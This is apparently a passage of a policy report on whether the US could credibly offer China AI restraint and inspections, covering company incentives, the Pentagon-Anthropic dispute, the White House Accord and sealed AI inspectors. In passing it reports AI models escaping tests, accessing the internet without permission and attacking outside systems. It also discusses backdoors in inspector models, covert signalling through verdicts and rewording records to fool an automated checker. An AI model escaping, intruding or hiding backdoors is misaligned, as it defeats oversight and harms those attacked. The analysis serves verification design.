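OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. That month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could threaten humanity's existence.

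Highly valued AI companies need to sell widely. A security regime might require them to limit sales, for example by letting defenders use a model that is good at hacking before most customers can. Anthropic already does this with its Mythos models, so companies will sometimes give up sales voluntarily. But Anthropic could change its policy next month, and a US president could not promise China that it wouldn't.

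American companies also compete with one another, so one that held back would lose customers to American rivals as well as Chinese ones. If they all agreed to hold back, they might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree on limiting what they sell. The government could help with this legal risk. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that one of the two officials leading the administration's AI task force is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law.

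Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that companies can also resist security measures that make them less efficient. Nvidia's lobbying against chip controls is a similar case. Mueller adds that companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate what AI will soon be able to do, because this attracts investment, and that the US government has a comparatively small voice. If the government tried to reassure China, American executives might at the same time be telling investors that their next model will change the balance of power.

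### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026, the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It argued that Claude was not ready to be used safely for either. The department held that it, rather than a private company, had to decide what was safe for its AI tools to do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

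On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. They told every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. A court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record justifying these actions "slim".

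The designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for criticising it, and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

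The appeals judges mainly disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The law covers acts that "manipulate" a system or "deny" its operation. The majority read these words neutrally and judged Anthropic by its actions, regardless of its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop deception and sabotage, whereas Anthropic had been open about the limits it set. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other companies unsure whether they can safely enforce their own contracts.

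The government has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The appeals court had been similarly cautious earlier in the case, weighing one company's financial losses against the risk of managing the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In October, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

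The government could refuse to buy Claude and make other companies avoid it, but by the time the appeals court ruled, the government still had not obtained Claude on the terms it wanted. A security regime could have the same problem. A treaty might require a company to scan a rival's software for flaws, for example, or let foreign inspectors into a data centre, and blacklisting a company that refused would not get either done.

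The Pentagon's argument would also occur to any foreign government to which the United States offered defensive AI services. If American generals worry that a company in San Francisco could restrict or alter a model they depend on, the operator of a Chinese power grid has much more reason to worry. China would probably want to run the model on its own machines, and the American company would then have to share the weights.

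### Informal control over releases

The government has had more success with vetoes. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes how officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws, and told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models for a while. They also put export controls on Claude Fable 5 that temporarily took it off the market. The NSA reportedly asked both companies to pause research on cryptography. Leicht argues that the companies mostly comply without being legally required to, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models increasingly alarm them.

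Some of this control is becoming routine. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI centre examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Leicht expects officials with this early access to start delaying releases they dislike, perhaps just by taking longer over the tests.

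A president could therefore credibly promise to hold back an American model for a few months. But the Glasswing case shows that doing so can also keep the model from people who would have used it for defence.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that a company should have:

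1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three.

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* notes that they will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors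 have no deadline for finishing their work.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only a start. The Accord mentions that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. It is currently worth very little as a concession to China, since companies can leave without penalty and no foreign government sees the results. Its main value may be practical, because six competitors accepted the same obligations at once and none is at a disadvantage for hiring an auditor. If the auditors do serious work, the United States will also have people who know how to check a frontier developer, whom it would need before it could offer inspections to anyone else.

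### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice interrupted its work for safety reasons. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

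A company can therefore stop quickly when it wants to. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which would have used up only about a sixth of a five-month lead even if all of OpenAI's work had stopped. Investors would probably be less patient with the much longer pause that a treaty might require. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems aware of this pressure. Basu reports that Altman postponed the company's sale of shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But on the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

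The pauses were also OpenAI's own decisions. They did not oblige Google or Anthropic to stop, and Chinese officials could not have confirmed that OpenAI's chips were idle. The US government could not have traded the pauses for a similar pause in China, although it might be able to use the halting system if a treaty ever called for a pause.

### What private ownership makes easier

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect commercial pressure to keep major AI advances fairly visible. A rival can try American AI products for itself, whereas even Truman had to ask how many bombs the United States had.

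Companies also disclose failures that a military project would probably classify. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. After an OpenAI model broke out of testing and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, took on evaluating what had gone wrong. The Anthropic lawsuits put a dispute about military AI into public court records, and foreign governments can read all of this without spying.

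This openness has limits. Vaynman and Volpe warn that a visible commercial business can hide military use of the same models. The US government is also becoming more secretive about its own role. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected in September that the framework for reviewing frontier models was confidential. If officials classify more of what they learn from the companies, rivals will lose some of the information that private ownership gives them.

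Civilian trade also gives governments something to share. In 1946 commercial atomic power was still years away, so the Americans could offer other countries only a distant benefit. AI services are already on sale, and Chinese companies wanted Claude badly enough to access it through thousands of false accounts. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well. AI services suit this approach because companies provide them every day.

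### Chinese companies and their government

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies too, but the Chinese government has stronger powers over them. A 2017 law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. Since 2023, companies have had to register many AI services with regulators before offering them to the public. In November 2020, soon after Jack Ma criticised regulators, they stopped a share sale by Ant Group, the Alibaba-linked financial company he founded, days before it was due to take place. Alibaba later accepted a fine of about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. Anthropic also angered the US government, but it sued and won in one of two courts.

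The Chinese government could probably enforce a promise about its companies more easily than the American government, which may be unable to enforce one. But outsiders would find a Chinese promise harder to check, because they can see less of what Chinese companies do and because a Chinese company that objected to secret orders would be unlikely to take its government to court.

The Chinese government does not seem to have complete control either, since Moonshot forwarded probably army-linked requests to Claude. The government could forbid further open-weight releases, but it cannot recall a model that people worldwide have already downloaded.

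Each government may also hold the other responsible for whatever its companies do, as American agencies came close to doing over distillation. If an American model broke out of a test and into a Chinese network, Chinese officials might not believe a company had caused it by accident.

### Four ways to give governments something to pledge

The most direct solution is a single national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Such a project could end the race between American companies, improve security and give a president control of something to offer in negotiations.

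Buying Anthropic and OpenAI, at $2 trillion and $1.4 trillion, would also cost the government roughly a hundred times as much as the Manhattan Project, after adjusting for inflation. Leicht thinks the government could get most of the control without buying anything, by using export laws and the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. He objects to such control because it would concentrate power. A government that controlled the best AI could use it to watch everyone else's chips and software, which would make its control very hard to undo, and intelligence agencies would make decisions that outsiders could no longer question. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that China would probably see a government AI project as a bid for dominance and might try to sabotage it.

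A multinational consortium might look less threatening. The research group Forethought has suggested learning from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member was a private company, Comsat, which initially held 61 per cent. Other countries got a share of the system and access to the service, while the United States kept most of the control. Intelsat started quickly under interim rules and replaced them with permanent ones only in 1973, which is a useful precedent for a leader that has only months to act.

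The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, the US-led satellite consortium, and set up its own system, Intersputnik. An AI consortium might similarly unite America's allies and leave China outside. Sharing AI is also riskier than sharing a telephone connection, because each new partner is another place from which someone could steal the weights. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, joined the Manhattan Project as a member of the British team.

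Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by using special hardware, separate networks or a hidden digital mark that inspectors could check. Anyone buying the members' military AI would have to accept the same rules. The cartel would not try to limit AI in general. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and restrict sales to outsiders.

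They think companies would join for commercial reasons, as companies in other industries have. Certified wood sells at a higher price, so timber companies accept forestry standards. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Diamond traders benefit from customs checks they could not carry out themselves. AI companies might similarly accept rules to win government contracts or get help with security.

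Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would fail if the first country to reach very advanced AI gained an overwhelming advantage, or if a member could gain much by cheating before others noticed. Automated AI research makes both more likely. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is another reason to doubt the cartel would work, because the military was using a commercial model and wanted fewer special restrictions on it. A state could also leave the mark off its secret weapons.

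Licensing would leave the companies in private hands. The United States took this approach to nuclear power in 1954, when Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to let private companies build and run reactors under government licences. An AI licence could require a developer to declare large training runs, pass safety tests and admit inspectors. A president could then offer China those inspections without the government having to own any models.

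Large companies can afford to comply with a licensing system more easily than their smaller competitors, so licensing might protect the present leaders. Regulators may also grow too close to the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Officials who can refuse a licence can also use that power to punish a company that criticises them. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Leicht proposes that Congress pass a law soon, before informal control becomes entrenched, and give much of the testing to independent evaluators.

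Licensing with independent testing looks like the best of the four for a leader with little time, because it can use the auditors the companies have already agreed to hire. It would give an American president something definite to offer, but it would do nothing about an open-weight model from a country that had not accepted the same rules.

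## AI inspectors and the objection that inspection is spying

A president who offered China inspections of American AI companies would want inspections of Chinese companies in return, and the Chinese government might say that the inspectors were spies. Soviet diplomats objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. AI could partly answer this objection, because a program can read a country's secret records, report only whether the country has kept an agreement, and keep no copy of what it read. Researchers have built parts of such a system, but no government is known to have used one to check an arms agreement.

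### The Soviet objection and its general form

Under the American plan, the Atomic Development Authority's staff would have run mines and plants inside the Soviet Union and searched the rest of the country for hidden ones. Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that unlimited inspection would interfere in countries' internal affairs, and he expected most members of the controlling body to side with the United States. Inspection also posed a military risk to the Soviet Union, because American planners had poor maps of the Soviet interior and a survey of its mines and factories would have given their bombers better targets.

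The objection that inspection is spying was convenient for Stalin, who was building a bomb and wanted to keep inspectors out. But American officials worried about their secrets too. In 1947, thorough inspectors would have discovered how weak the American arsenal was. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites a 1951 CIA report on disarmament, which concluded that freer inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. The report recommended limiting inspections.

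Coe and Vaynman ask why countries pay for arms races when an agreement would leave both sides better off. The usual answer is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A country could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but it refuses because they would also learn things that would help the rival attack.

Their model has one country that might build a forbidden weapon and another that checks on it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first country will keep the agreement if

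*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k*

- *λ* is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon before the other side can react.
- *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- *S* is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheat loses on discovery.
- *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than after being caught without it, and *k* is the cost of trying.

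Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success, inspectors need at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, they need 87.5 per cent. A weapon that a country can build quickly therefore requires much closer inspection.

There is also a limit to how much inspection a country can safely allow. As inspectors see more, their government learns more about the other country's weak points, and eventually it would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the inspections one side needs don't reveal more than the other can safely show.

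Iraq went over that limit in the 1990s. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

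An AI agreement could also face the objection that inspection is spying. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to restrain the great powers, but they also recommend "transparency into datacenters". A government that expected sabotage would be reluctant to show its rival how its data centres worked.

### Where atomic energy and AI fall

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who proposed the AI cartel, identified two properties that make some technologies harder to inspect than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else the inspectors will see. The table compares AI with some older cases.

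| Technology | Is military use easy to recognise? | Is the technology widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos, 1970s | Yes | No | Treaties that satellites could check |
| Large warships, 1920s | Yes | Yes | Treaties that relied on spies and press reports |
| Atomic energy | No | No | Intrusive inspections |
| Satellites and spacecraft, from the 1970s | No | Yes | No treaty against anti-satellite weapons |
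| AI | Usually not | Yes | No treaty so far |

An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside. But the plant is separate from the rest of the economy, and inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets, but West Germany still accepted inspections.

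The same AI model can write software for a bank and help plan a military operation, and it may do both on the same chips. Vaynman and Volpe expect this overlap to obstruct international controls on military AI. They suggest that governments agree on how they will behave instead of what they may possess, although governments would then discover a violation only after it had done harm.

By contrast, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that other countries could verify a ban on building superintelligence, because such a project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the economy. Their argument would be plausible if governments built superintelligence in isolated laboratories, but in 2026 the companies closest to building it also sell their models to the public.

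*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes a position between the two. A large training cluster is fairly easy to find but difficult to inspect without exposing secrets. An inspector who checked how the chips were connected and used could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do military work and how a company organises its research.

### An inspection inside a sealed computer

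One solution Coe and Vaynman consider is a third party that sees everything and reveals only whether a country has complied. Human inspectors are poorly suited to this because they remember what they saw and intelligence agencies can recruit them. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose giving the job to an AI model. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The regulator and the company agree on a model and its instructions. The model then reads the company's code and database but can answer only "YES" or "NO".

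An arms inspection might work similarly. Suppose the United States and China have agreed not to train AI on methods for making viruses more infectious, and the United States wants to check a Chinese company.

1. The two governments agree on the rule, the model's instructions and a set of practice cases to which they already know the answers.
2. Both test the same model. Each calculates a hash of its weights, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file.
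3. Engineers from both countries examine a computer and install it in a shielded room in China. It has no network connection and no permanent storage.
4. The company loads its code, training data and logs. American inspectors cannot read them, but they can check that the fingerprints match ones recorded during training.
5. The model reads the records. A separate, much simpler program lets out only "compliant" or "not compliant", at a time that both sides chose beforehand, so the model cannot send a message through its wording or its speed.
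6. Both governments receive the answer together. They switch off the power to clear the memory and destroy any part that might still hold data.
7. If the answer is "not compliant", the company can explain itself. If the dispute continues, a joint committee looks at the suspicious records and nothing else.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a continuous form of inspection. One country would write a filter, and the other would run it on all its AI models' inputs and outputs. The filter would return only "permitted" or "not permitted", and a multinational committee working without an outside network connection could examine anything the filter rejected.

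A two-word answer reveals very little, but many answers together can reveal a lot. Someone free to choose any 20 yes-or-no questions could pick out one item from about a million. The governments would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

### What nuclear inspectors already do

Missile inspectors used a limited answer of this kind in the 1980s. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but they later realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty allowed less access, and the Americans devised a sensor for one Soviet missile factory. It could show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Inspectors also had equipment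 to distinguish missile types by the neutrons they emitted, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes.

Warheads are more secret than missiles, because the radiation they give off contains clues to their design. An information barrier is a closed box that measures the radiation and shows only a green or red light. The light might turn green if the object contains more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one. No treaty has yet used one to check that warheads have been dismantled.

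The warhead's owner worries that the detector will leak secrets, while the inspector worries that it will always report a pass. One solution is to build several identical detectors and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. An AI model is easier to share, because each government can test an exact copy at home. But engineers learn much less from taking a model apart than from taking a detector apart.

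A zero-knowledge method convinces an inspector that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one for warheads. The inspector picks a genuine warhead, perhaps from a deployed missile, as a standard. A machine fires neutrons through this warhead and through another that the owner says is identical, and detectors count the neutrons that come out the other side.

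The counts would reveal the warhead's design, so the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting number. The owner loads 300 counts where a genuine warhead would add 700, and 600 where it would add 400. A genuine warhead therefore brings every detector to 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about its shape.

To catch an owner who chooses starting numbers that suit a fake, the inspector decides at random which set of loaded detectors goes with which object. A cheat has an even chance of escaping detection each time, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so ten times in a row. Researchers tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes.

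Cryptographers have similar proofs for computer data, with guarantees that rest on mathematics. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether such proofs could let someone check an AI's conclusion while the evidence stays secret. It notes that earlier research found limits on how short such a proof can be when the calculation relies on an outside source of answers.

Speed is a more immediate problem. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, report that running a language model under cryptographic protection takes hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds per token, a model that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before giving its verdict would need about 23 days. A sealed computer is much faster, but its guarantees depend on good engineering and a reliable model.

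Inspectors should still use ordinary programs wherever the rule is exact. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, to check solutions to a simple colouring puzzle, and it was right only 35 per cent of the time. Today's models are far better, but a few lines of code can check the puzzle without error. An inspection could use ordinary code to add up computing time and AI to judge whether a laboratory's notes describe forbidden research.

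### Secure hardware and structured transparency

Some chips can already isolate a program from the rest of the computer and certify which program is running. An inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip replies with a digital signature that covers both this number and a fingerprint of the program. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old signature.

Duddu and He ran language models on such hardware and trained them to resist questions designed to extract secrets. A second program checked each answer and reworded it if it revealed too much. Very little secret information leaked in tests on three tasks, including answering questions about private documents. The models' scores on other work fell by less than six percentage points.

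The design assumes that everyone trusts the company that made the chip. China would have to trust an American company such as Nvidia or Intel with its secrets, and the United States would be just as wary of Huawei. It also leaves out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from clues such as timing or power use.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid this problem. Their device would split the light in every optical fibre entering or leaving a data centre and record fingerprints of the traffic. An inspector could later pick some of the traffic, and the owner would have to send matching data to a secure checking facility. This would make it hard to load false records in the fourth step of the sealed inspection. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could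 build a demonstration device in a few months.

Sealed inspections are one form of the structured transparency that Drexler recommends to rival states. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) combines several ways of controlling what an investigator can learn, such as blanking out details, limiting the number of questions, blocking improper ones and having AI search only for agreed threats. Drexler wants governments to use these tools at home, for example against bioterrorism, and to reassure one another about their weapons. The tools would make the surveillance in his 2019 proposal less threatening, but someone would still have to decide which questions were proper.

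Daley adds a stricter test, which he calls filterability, that the inspected country should be able to confirm for itself what an inspection collected, kept and disclosed. He thinks it is still conjecture that anyone could achieve this for a large data centre against a hostile state.

### Watching from outside

AI could also reduce the need for inspectors to enter a country. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, but they reached a similar agreement in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to count missile silos. AI systems could search satellite images of a whole country for new data centres and compare the results with electricity use, chip shipments and job advertisements.

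*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as only a supplement to stronger methods. An image can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are computing.

Some sensor checks reveal almost nothing beyond the fact being checked. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one that measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted computer at a known place. If the reply arrives within a hundredth of a second, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The paper rates this check as not invasive, whereas video inspections are relatively invasive to set up.

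Better analysis also makes spying more effective. Daley points out that a series of harmless-looking compliance reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially if a rival combined the reports with other data. A rival could also store the reports and study them later with stronger AI. The inspected country might respond by providing less information, which would leave more doubt about whether it was complying, and the other side would then demand more access.

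### How a sealed inspection could fail

The choice of model would be contentious. If an American company had trained it, Chinese officials might suspect that it would wrongly accuse China or overlook American violations. Americans would have similar fears about a Chinese model. Shumailov and colleagues assume that experts have already checked the model for known weaknesses and backdoors.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that only a particular signal triggers. For example, a model might judge records correctly but always answer "compliant" when they contain a certain odd phrase. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three other researchers proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical amount of testing would find. For some simple models, even studying the weights would not reveal them. Joint examination would therefore catch careless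 tampering but could miss a backdoor planted by an expert.

Each government could bring its own model, and the records would have to pass inspection by both. A backdoor in China's model would not get a Chinese violation past the American one. The American model could not leak much, because the simple program would still release only one of two answers. But the American model could give a false "not compliant" to signal that it had found something of interest to American intelligence.

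An honest model can also make mistakes that a cheating company can exploit. If the company has a copy of the model, it can reword its records thousands of times until the copy classifies them as compliant, then submit that version. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback of using open models. It would help if the company had to submit fingerprints of its records before the governments picked the inspecting model at random from several they had already approved.

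*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) warns that an automated inspector will find a violator compliant if it lacks the relevant facts, and that gathering them all could take an enormous amount of data. An AI inspector would therefore need evidence from outside the company, such as power readings or recorded network traffic.

False alarms could do as much damage as missed violations. Suppose a treaty leads to 1,000 sealed inspections a year and 10 of the sites are breaking the rules. If the model detects 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant sites, it will raise about 9.5 correct alarms and 19.8 false ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. If only one site in 1,000 is cheating, about 95 per cent of the alarms will be false. For nine alarms in ten to be correct at that rate of cheating, the model could wrongly flag only about one compliant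 site in 9,500.

A second model would help if its errors were unrelated to the first's. If both had to agree before raising an alarm, false alarms would fall from about 20 a year to 0.4, and the two would still detect 90 per cent of violations. But models trained on similar data are likely to misread the same records.

Each alarm might require people to look at the secrets that the sealed computer was meant to protect. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms also make an agreement harder to sustain, because a country may be punished even if it complies. A similar problem helped defeat a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, but Khrushchev offered three. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

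Finally, a country can obey the rules at every site it declares and break them somewhere else. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a country could hide a data centre under the sea and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it. It is unclear whether anyone could build one there large enough to train a frontier model. Hidden sites on land are a more familiar problem, and a sealed computer does not help find them.

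### What exists and what is still a proposal

| Method | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Visits by human inspectors | Long in use at nuclear sites, and possible at data centres now |
| Sensors that identify a banned missile | Used under the 1987 missile treaty |
| Information barriers for warheads | Working prototypes |
| Zero-knowledge comparison of warheads | Tested on metal cubes |
| AI models on isolated hardware that filter their answers | Tested on three tasks, none of them an arms inspection |
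| Fingerprints of all traffic at a data centre | A design |
| A sealed AI inspection trusted by rival states | A proposal |

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The researchers found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. A government could begin with whistleblowers and interviews, which need little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

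Later papers are no more confident about the technical methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments could already inspect data centres in person, but that this needs many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It cites a judgement that the strictest form of AI audit, designed to detect active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its own plan could leak sensitive information. That plan begins with the kind of on-site inspection the Soviet Union objected to.

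Governments could also misuse these tools. A device that checks what a chip is doing might also be able to switch it off, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing methods for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Daley thinks AI will need much shorter rounds of joint testing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests starting with export controls. The United States already wants to know where its chips are and who is using them, and some Chinese buyers might accept a sealed check in return for a licence. A verification failure under export controls would be much less dangerous than one under a treaty.

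## Whether defensive AI avoids the security dilemma

Sealed inspections could show a rival that the leader was keeping an agreement, but the rival might still fear what the agreement allowed. Even a defence can make a rival feel less safe and lead it to arm in response. Supporters of defensive AI hope to avoid this security dilemma, because repairing software or detecting a disease seems to endanger nobody. Some defensive AI services do avoid it, but others could help the leader attack a rival or escape retaliation afterwards.

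### Jervis's four worlds

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the standard account of the dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) points out that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. States rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies.

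How bad the dilemma gets depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier. Jervis asks how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. If 50 cents is enough and one country adds $100 million of arms, its neighbour can restore its safety with $50 million, the first country can answer with $25 million, and the race soon dies out. If it takes two dollars to offset one, every response is bigger than the last. If a state would gain by striking first, it also has a reason not to wait when it feels threatened.

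It also matters whether arms for defence look different from arms for attack. A fortress cannot invade anyone, whereas a tank can either stop an invasion or lead one. If the difference is clear, a peaceful state can show its intentions by building only fortresses, and a state that starts buying tanks gives its neighbours some warning. Jervis combines these two conditions into four possible worlds:

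| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Arms for attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | A dilemma exists, but peaceful states can usually manage it |
| Arms for attack and defence look different | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most of history has been closest to the top right. But leaders can misjudge which world they are in. In 1914, trenches and machine guns favoured defence so strongly that even Germany, with powerful enemies on both sides, could have been secure behind its own lines. Leaders believed instead that attack had the advantage, and they rushed to strike first.

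### How the bomb made the Soviet Union less safe

The atomic monopoly best fits the most dangerous of Jervis's worlds. Nobody could defend a city against an atomic bomb, and a bomb meant to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe looked the same as one meant for a surprise attack on Moscow. The United States, which had no reason to fear atomic retaliation, was also much safer than its rival. Jervis warns that a state which becomes invulnerable by being stronger than others can use its safety to exploit them.

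On 8 August 1945, two days after Hiroshima, the American ambassador told Stalin he was glad their countries were allies again, according to the record in the Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?* Twelve days later, the State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee, chaired by secret police chief Lavrenty Beria, to supervise all Soviet work on atomic energy. The historian David Holloway explains in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Soviet leaders expected the war with Japan to end soon anyway, and saw the bombing as directed against them.

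Hiroshima made the bomb a national priority for the Soviet Union, but it sped up a programme that already existed. In September 1942, the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on fission and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The Soviet government had also approved an increase in uranium production in May 1945.

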